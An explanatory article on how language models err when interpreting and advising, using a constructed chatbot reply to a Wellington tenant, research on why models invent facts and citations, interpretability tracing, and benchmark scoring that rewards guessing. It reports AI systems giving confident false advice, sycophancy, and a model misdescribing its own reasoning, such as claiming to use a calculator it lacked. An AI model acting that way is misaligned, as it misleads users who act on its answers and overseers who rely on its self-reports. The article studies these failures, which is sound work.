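# How language models fail when they interpret and advise: invented facts, unsupported inference, unearned confidence, bias and oversimplification

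## What goes wrong when a language model interprets or advises?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Some users want a fact or a piece of code, while others paste in a contract, a blood test or a news story about a study and ask what it means. The answer to that question is interpretive text, which explains what something means. Users often then ask what to do about it, and the answer is advisory text, which recommends an action.

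When language models interpret or advise, recurring errors can include inventing details, drawing conclusions that the document does not support, sounding surer than they should, taking one country's law or values for granted, and dropping important qualifications. Using evidence up to December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems still sometimes gave false information and misleading advice, and did worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Existing techniques lowered the failure rates, but not to the level many high-stakes settings require.

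### How a model writes

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token.

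The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever the prediction is off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that no statement in that text is labeled true or false. The model learns to approximate the overall pattern of fluent language, so a correct account of a tenancy rule and a wrong one train it in the same way. The text also stops at a cutoff date, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, notes that the model absorbs the text's errors, biases and outdated information along with its knowledge.

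A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a landlord's letter, it might produce another letter. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people prefer or that prove correct. The guide for life scientists warns of a side effect called sycophancy, in which the model changes an answer to agree with the user even though the evidence has not changed. Since January 2025, gains in ability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets "reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Many products also add retrieval, which searches for documents the model can use in its answer. The model still writes its reply by predicting one token at a time, and a fluent sentence is not evidence that it looked anything up.

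### How interpretation and advice differ from factual questions

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" Each model gave a different expansion, including an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and all three were wrong. These replies are easy to score because the question has a right answer. A reply is right, wrong or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. Many tests of factual accuracy work this way, including SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 factual questions that Kalai and colleagues use.

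There is no answer key for interpreting a landlord's letter. Two good housing lawyers might read the same paragraph differently, and they would probably advise a tenant who wants to stay no matter what differently from one who plans to leave in June. An explanation also makes many claims at once, some of them vague, so nobody can mark the whole of it right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues identify this problem as an obstacle to defining and measuring false output. They avoid it by reasoning about an abstract set of errors, which is reasonable in a mathematical proof but doesn't help anyone who has to grade an explanation of a letter.

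People who ask for an explanation of a lease or a scan often can't easily check the answer, and they may act on it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how false content can cause harm when users believe it, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or pass it on. Its example is a summary of patient records with false content that could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST considers the problem particularly relevant to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields that demand context or expertise. Most requests for interpretation or advice fall into these categories.

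### A constructed example: the landlord's letter

No such tenant, letter or reply exists; the case only serves to show the failures side by side. In February a tenant in Wellington, New Zealand, receives this letter:

> From 1 May the weekly rent for your flat will rise from $550 to $600, unless you return the enclosed renewal form by 31 March. In April an electrician will need access to every flat in the building.

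The tenant pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks what it means and what to do. The chatbot replies in three sentences: "The letter means that your rent will go up to $600 on 1 May. Because your landlord is trying to force you out, section 12 of the Residential Rent Notice (Fairness) Act entitles you to refuse the increase and pay your old rent into escrow at the county court, as tenants normally do. Your landlord cannot do anything about it."

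The Act does not exist. This is confabulation, a plausible false detail that fills a gap in knowledge. The name sounds right because real statutes have similar names, and "section 12" makes it look as if someone had checked the statute.

The reply presents the landlord's wish to force the tenant out as following from the letter. This is an unsupported inference, because the letter gives no reason for the increase. The landlord may well have that motive, but the claim is still not faithful to the letter. Faithfulness requires the source to support everything in an interpretation, whether or not it is true of the world.

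Some American states let tenants pay rent to a court during a dispute. New Zealand does not have county courts. The reply relies on American law and, in the phrase "as tenants normally do", on American customs, perhaps because the dollar signs made American text the more likely continuation. This is one form of bias. Another is that the same question in Māori or Samoan might get a worse answer, which the tenant would find harder to notice. NIST lists such gaps between languages under harmful bias and names unrepresentative training data as a possible cause.

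The reply sounds equally certain about the rent, which is in the letter, and the Act, which is not in the letter or anywhere else. People commonly call this overconfidence, but the term has a stricter meaning when it is measured: average confidence that exceeds average accuracy across many answers. A single wrong answer therefore cannot establish it. If a model gives a thousand answers with 90% confidence and a hundred are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, though it has still misinformed the people who got those hundred answers.

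The costliest failure for the tenant is oversimplification, the loss of a qualification that changes what the reader should do. It occurs in the sentence that looks safest, "your rent will go up to $600 on 1 May". Every figure in that sentence comes from the letter, so a fact-checker looking for inventions would find none. But the sentence leaves out that the tenant could keep the old rent, and save $2,600 over a year, by returning a form before 31 March.

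The middle sentence contains four of the five failures. They depend on one another, since the supposed motive is the basis for the supposed right, and the American court is where the tenant would exercise it. Deleting the fake Act would still leave the tenant with a grievance and direct them to the wrong court. An evaluation that counts faulty sentences would record one error here, although the sentence contains at least three unsupported claims.

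### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The non-existent Act is popularly called a "hallucination". Researchers also use the word, but not always for the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that in machine learning it originally referred to filling in ungrounded details, which some researchers did on purpose. They note that it is often defined as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, but that it now covers a vast range of failures. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. Aarhus University's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, which presents an objection to the term, gives its standard meaning in AI as a response that the training data do not justify. If the landlord does want the tenant out, the claim about motive is unfaithful to the tenant's letter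 but true, so some researchers would call it a hallucination and others would not.

Clinicians object to the word "hallucination" for a different reason. In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, but a program that predicts text perceives nothing. The word suggests that the model misread its input. In a 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton proposed "confabulation" as closer to clinical usage. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

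*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, may fill gaps in memory with false stories that fit the rest of their lives. These patients don't intend to deceive and typically believe what they say. Models produce something similar when information is missing, or when a prompt is vague or rests on a false premise. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and models may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

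The parallel is only in behaviour. A model has no memories of a life to lose or distort, and de Boer and colleagues describe the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. They also don't apply the word to errors that the model picked up from its training data, because in those cases it is "simply misinformed". So the word implies that an error came from a process that filled a gap with something coherent.

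Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that sets the random draw). In their example, a model is asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude misconceptions that a model learned and repeats consistently, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and they think it unhelpful to put all of these under one word. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a technical paper from 2026, still uses the narrow sense, for cases where the model answers without sufficient knowledge and its answers then disagree from sample to sample.

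This definition is practical because anyone can test for a confabulation by asking again, and semantic entropy, the measure in the title of the 2024 paper, automates the comparison of the answers. But if the tenant asked ten times, the replies might give the Act ten different names and mention the American court every time. Only the Act would then be a confabulation in the narrow sense. The court would be a stable error, and repetition would make it look more trustworthy.

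Another explanation is that language models produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech without regard for truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his essay beside a 2024 paper of the same title by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, so bullshit "need not be false". Hicks and his co-authors call it soft bullshit when there is only indifference to truth, and hard bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the enterprise. They are certain that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They are more tentative in claiming that it produces hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a program can have anything like intentions. They concede that rocks are also indifferent to truth, but ChatGPT, unlike a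 rock, produces text that reads like assertion.

On the philosophers' account, nothing has malfunctioned when the reply cites a fake Act. The system exists to produce convincing text, and it produces true and false sentences with the same indifference to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced an index to measure this indifference and a test of 2,400 scenarios across 100 AI assistants. It found that post-training on human feedback made the problem significantly worse. This complicates the philosophers' diagnosis, which rests mainly on next-word prediction. If indifference rises with what developers reward, at least part of it results from their training choices and could change. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that false output is an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives, not an inherent deficiency of language models.

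"Confabulation" seems the best of these words for an invented detail, since it describes filling a gap without implying anything about perception or purpose. However, NIST records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software, and "confabulation", a term from memory clinics, is open to the same objection. NIST nevertheless adopts "confabulation" and extends it to any false content that a system presents with confidence, as well as to output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts an earlier statement. That definition would cover both the fake Act and the landlord's motive, although a tenant has to check the Act by searching for it and the motive by rereading the letter.

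From here on, "confabulation" means a plausible false detail that fills a gap in knowledge, whether or not the detail changes from run to run. "Hallucination" appears only in "hallucination rate", a benchmark's measure of false answers. Some benchmarks divide the number of false answers by all questions and others by only the questions the model attempted, so the same model can have two quite different rates on the same test.

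## Why do models invent facts?

The reply to the tenant in Wellington cited section 12 of an Act that does not exist. Some false output comes from errors in the training data, and the model could have picked up the Act from a bad web page. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained only on true statements, including many that say "I don't know", would still produce falsehoods, and they give a lower limit on how often.

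### Writing answers and judging them

Their proof links writing an answer to judging one. In the judging task, which they call "is it valid?", a classifier labels each candidate answer as valid or an error. Half of the candidates are valid answers drawn from the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible wrong answers.

Nobody has to build this classifier, because any language model can serve as one. A model gives every possible answer a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible wrong answers. Label an answer valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The mistakes of this classifier then limit how truthful the model's own writing can be:

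> error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and those answers' share of the training text.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, then, ignoring leap years and abstention for now, there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones. The model has no information about which date is right, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right to reject the 364 wrong dates, but it also rejects the right one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364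 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test, so each wrong answer has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model must give that answer a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its weight. Valid answers that the classifier rejects also lead to errors, but for a different reason. A calibrated model gives the answers below the threshold, as a group, the same total probability that they have in the training text. The few valid answers in that group can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, and the rest goes to errors.

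A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The bound still holds for it, because the program is badly miscalibrated. If the training text abstains on 10% of questions and the program on all of them, δ is 90% and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining should leave a well-trained model with a small δ, because a model that gave the answers above the threshold too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities. OpenAI nevertheless argues that false answers are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. To abstain reliably, a model has to imitate its training text less closely, and that change has to come from post-training. Post-training has not yet fully achieved this, partly because of how developers score models.

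### Birthdays, capitals and facts seen once

With enough text, a model can learn that "Greetings" is correct and "Greatings" is not, because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern lets it infer a person's birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

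A model can memorise a birthday from a single mention, so its errors need not be about people whose birthdays appear only once in the training text. Single mentions matter because they indicate how much is missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's log belong to species logged only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of being a species new to the log. Likewise, the share of birthdays that appear only once is an estimate of the chance that the next question is about someone whose birthday the text never gave.

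These missing birthdays don't affect training, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training ended. A classifier fixed before the draw has an average misclassification rate of one half on them. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of about 100% on these questions.

The full statement, which Kalai and colleagues prove in a supplement, includes some corrections. With N training examples, a share s of them giving facts that appear once, and |E| wrong answers to each question, there is at least a 99% probability that

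> error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model's error rate must be at least 18.0% minus δ. With a million examples, this minimum drops to 7.7% minus δ. With 100,000, the sampling term alone is 33 points, which puts the bound below zero. The theorem then no longer guarantees errors, though the model may still make them.

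For large samples, a calibrated model's error rate can come close to the floor. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every date in its training text. For people whose dates are not in the text, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks a date at random. In the 100-million case, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

Most national capitals appear in the training text many times. If none appears only once, s is zero and the formula gives no floor. The lack of a floor doesn't prove that a model will get capitals right, but the memorising model would get them right, and real models rarely miss them.

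These results hold for an idealised setting in which the training text contains no falsehoods, each fact has a single wording, and users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that right answers are random and independent of one another. That fits birthdays much better than law, where a reader can often work out which statute applies from the country and the subject. The singleton result therefore accounts well for a wrong date or section number, but explains little about why a model would attribute a motive to a landlord. It also covers only pretrained models, before post-training has changed their answers.

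In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varying how many of the facts appeared only once. The hallucination rate, here the share of generated statements that were false, rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to rise by half as much as that share because miscalibration also increased. Small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, also produced fewer falsehoods when fewer of the invented biographies in their training data appeared only once.

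The theory also implies that a miscalibrated model can have a lower error rate, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-small's error rate by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition raised the error rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between errors and one-off facts better than they support any particular way of using it to reduce errors. Two of the theorem's authors reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a test by a group less connected to them would be useful.

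### Invented references

References to academic papers are among the best-known things that models invent. On this account they should be fairly safe, because a typical paper appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined 636 citations in 84 short papers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to fabricated works.

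Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, repeated the exercise in mental health. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, for six literature reviews with at least 20 citations each. They searched for all 176 citations in Google Scholar and other databases, and checked the journal issue itself when in doubt. They found no real source for 35 citations (19.9%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained an error such as a wrong year, volume or DOI (the permanent code that links to an article). In total, 56% of the citations were fabricated or faulty, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "nearly two-thirds".

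A quick check would have missed many of the fabrications. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of them, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

The results varied with the subject:

| Disorder reviewed | Fabricated citations | Real citations without any error |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
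| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Linardon and colleagues chose disorders ranging from much studied to little studied, and they suggest that the training data contain less about the little-studied ones. This is plausible, but they could not inspect the data. They also had only one review for each combination of disorder and review type, so a single bad reply could account for much of a difference. The worst result, 11 fabrications among 24 citations, came from a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder. By their count, only about a dozen trials of such treatments existed. A review can cite other kinds of work, but asking for at least 20 references on a subject with so little research probably makes a model more likely to invent some.

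Kalai and colleagues suggest that references fail because the network represents them poorly, even if they appeared often in its training data. They give the example of an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it trains on. A modern network can use much more context, but it is still less reliable than a database at keeping authors, titles and years together. The 64 real references with errors look like this kind of failure. The gradient across disorders looks more like the result of too little data, and both causes could operate at once.

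Neither study describes current models, and many chatbots now search for references before giving them. But the mechanism also matters outside academic work, because the tenant's fake Act and the invented cases that lawyers have cited in court filings resemble fabricated references.

### Familiar names and missing facts

An assistant may decline one question and invent an answer to the next, and a pretrained model's tendency to guess does not explain why. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced each other. They then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model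 to see whether its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

The model completed the bare words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". One would expect this from pretraining, since the sentence calls for a sport and Batkin is not a known athlete. When asked the question in its role as assistant, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

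The tracing suggested that the question-and-answer format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. When a name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress both groups and the model answers. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport (in one case chess). When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

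This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. For Karpathy, the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined there too. Recognizing the name had apparently switched off the default refusal, and the model then named a paper that a deep-learning researcher could plausibly have written.

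A question about rent in New Zealand also consists of familiar topics, so the model may well invent the Act in the same way, though nobody has traced such a case. The explanation is partial even for the Karpathy example. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successes.

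### Internal signals of a false answer

If a model's internal activity differs between recognition and ignorance, a program might use that activity to detect invented answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in six open models in *H-Neurons*. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer. They then fitted a classifier that kept only the most informative neurons, fewer than one in a thousand.

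The classifier for Gemma-3-27B used these neurons to sort true from false trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, against 65.2% with the same number of random neurons. It reached 95.9% on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly to these questions, with an accuracy of 43.1%, worse than random guessing.

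Gao and colleagues also amplified the neurons, which generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret this as "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of the truth. The same neurons predicted false answers in the versions of the models from before post-training. This fits the argument that pretraining creates the tendency to guess, while post-training seems to add the default refusal in Claude that restrains guessing.

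*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two small models, one of them built for medicine, and found that detection still worked. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, detection in Gemma 3 4B scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on web questions. But the study kept only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which makes the task easier and leaves out questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The scoring also treated refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined could count as a hallucination.

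The evidence that false answers originate in these neurons is weaker. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation of a causal effect, but if the neurons produced errors, switching them off should raise accuracy. The neurons seem to be useful indicators of false answers, but there is little reason yet to treat them as the source.

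These internal signals may not indicate falsehood either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish false answers that have no basis in the model's stored knowledge from those that come from a misleading association. They found that internal activity mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, so errors from association looked much like correct answers and standard detectors failed on them. Such a detector, like the test of asking again, might catch the tenant's fake Act but miss the American county court.

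Two papers from autumn 2026 tested such detectors. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) found that selected neurons in three open models could predict a false answer before the model had written any of it. A product could then search or abstain instead. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much internal activity improves a detector that already uses all the information available from the output. It raised AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and 0.004 on open-ended ones. Explanations and advice are open-ended, so internal activity may add almost nothing to detecting errors in them.

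### Invented accounts of the model's own reasoning

When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, the model may describe a method it didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked to explain, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign of that method in their tracing.

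A model can confabulate about its own workings. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its explanation may not match what it did. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. The researchers call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, which means making a claim without regard for whether it is true. If the tenant asks how the chatbot knows about section 12, it could similarly describe a search of the statute book that never took place.

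Some self-explanations do agree with the tracing. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, the model proposed asking about visual disturbances and explained that it suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word had appeared, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model instead proposed a question suited to a gallbladder problem. In a case of possible heart failure, the model recommended asking about chest pain and gave an equally orderly explanation about telling heart conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine from the tracing whether it had considered those conditions at all.

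## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Post-training has only partly taught models to say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, so a model that admits ignorance gets the same score as one that makes up a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who are always taking an exam and lose nothing by guessing.

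### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test asks for a birthday that the model doesn't know. "I don't know" scores zero, while a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, saying "I don't know" is never the best reply, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right, however unsure the model is.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

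> p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.6 points from answering at L = 1 and 0.2 points at L = 3, but it would lose a full point on average at L = 9. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect: a test that gives 75% credit for a blank sets the same threshold as one with a penalty of 3.

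Some school examinations have used penalties of this kind for decades. The hard part is choosing L, because no single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

Results from two OpenAI models show how scoring by accuracy alone favors guessing. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. When researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%,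 slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten tests that appeared on influential leaderboards in mid-2025. These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software problems for models to fix) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

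The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Of the ten benchmarks, it is the closest to a request for advice, but even there a reply that admits ignorance could score below a confident mistake. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors.

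At least one leaderboard has since started to reward models for avoiding false answers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now gives this a 5% weight in its overall index, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But much of the remaining 85% still comes from tests that a model either passes or fails, including a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam on which abstaining earns no points.

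### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. To see how this would affect developers' choices, they tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

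The left-hand columns below come from the ordinary test, where the question includes no scoring rule. For the last column, the model was told that abstaining would earn half credit, which is equivalent to L = 1. Each cell shows the result without the check, then with it. The error figures are the accuracy minus the published score at L = 1, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
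|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who watches only accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score.

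Stating the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 without the penalty in the question and 0.22 with it. The models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, whereas a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero.

The check also appeared to raise accuracy by one or two points at L = 0, but this is weaker evidence that it helps. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which might well have raised accuracy on the ordinary test too. The evidence is stronger at L = 1, where the check was the same with and without a stated rule and raised the score in both cases. This suggests that the penalty itself made the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty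 also let the models adjust to it.

### Reading the AA-Omniscience benchmark

The first version of AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors, has 6,000 short-answer questions, which a program built on GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" is wrong. Models answer from memory, without search, and another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

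The benchmark reports three numbers:

- **Accuracy** is correct answers divided by all questions.
- **Net score** is correct answers minus incorrect ones, per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100.
- **Hallucination rate** is incorrect answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

The net score uses the L = 1 rule, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% confident. But the model's instructions don't include a confidence threshold, only the statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows these instructions but misses points it could expect to gain by answering at lower confidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to about 33%.

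When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores have since risen a lot, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and cut the set to 3,000. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

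These two figures are enough to estimate the third. If 79 answers in 100 are right and the net score is 67, about 12 must be wrong. Those 12 are among the 21 replies that were not correct, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. This does not mean that more than half of its answers are false. Ignoring partial answers, it answered roughly 91 of every 100 questions, and about 13% of those answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rate, 4%. Even if they got nothing right, they would give about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12 for Fable 5.2. That is a real difference, but much smaller than the one between 57% and 4%.

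A low rate alone does not make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the next lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. OpenAI uses the example of a question in Māori to explain why small models can do well on this measure. A model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the nine questions it left unanswered and still got the same 12 wrong, its accuracy would rise to 88%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because wrong answers would now make up all of its replies that were not correct.

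Two models with opposite habits can have almost the same net score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives September results on the older questions. The last two columns are approximate values derived from those results.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 42 | 15% | 7–8 | 13 |
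| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 43 | 51% | 19 | 23 |

Someone who can check an answer quickly might prefer Astra, which gives 13 more right answers per 100 questions. The tenant in Wellington can't easily check a statute and would be better off with Argon. The two models have the same net score because it counts a wrong answer as exactly as harmful as a right one is useful. The last column is the most useful figure for someone who already has an answer on the screen, but the benchmark's published results don't include it.

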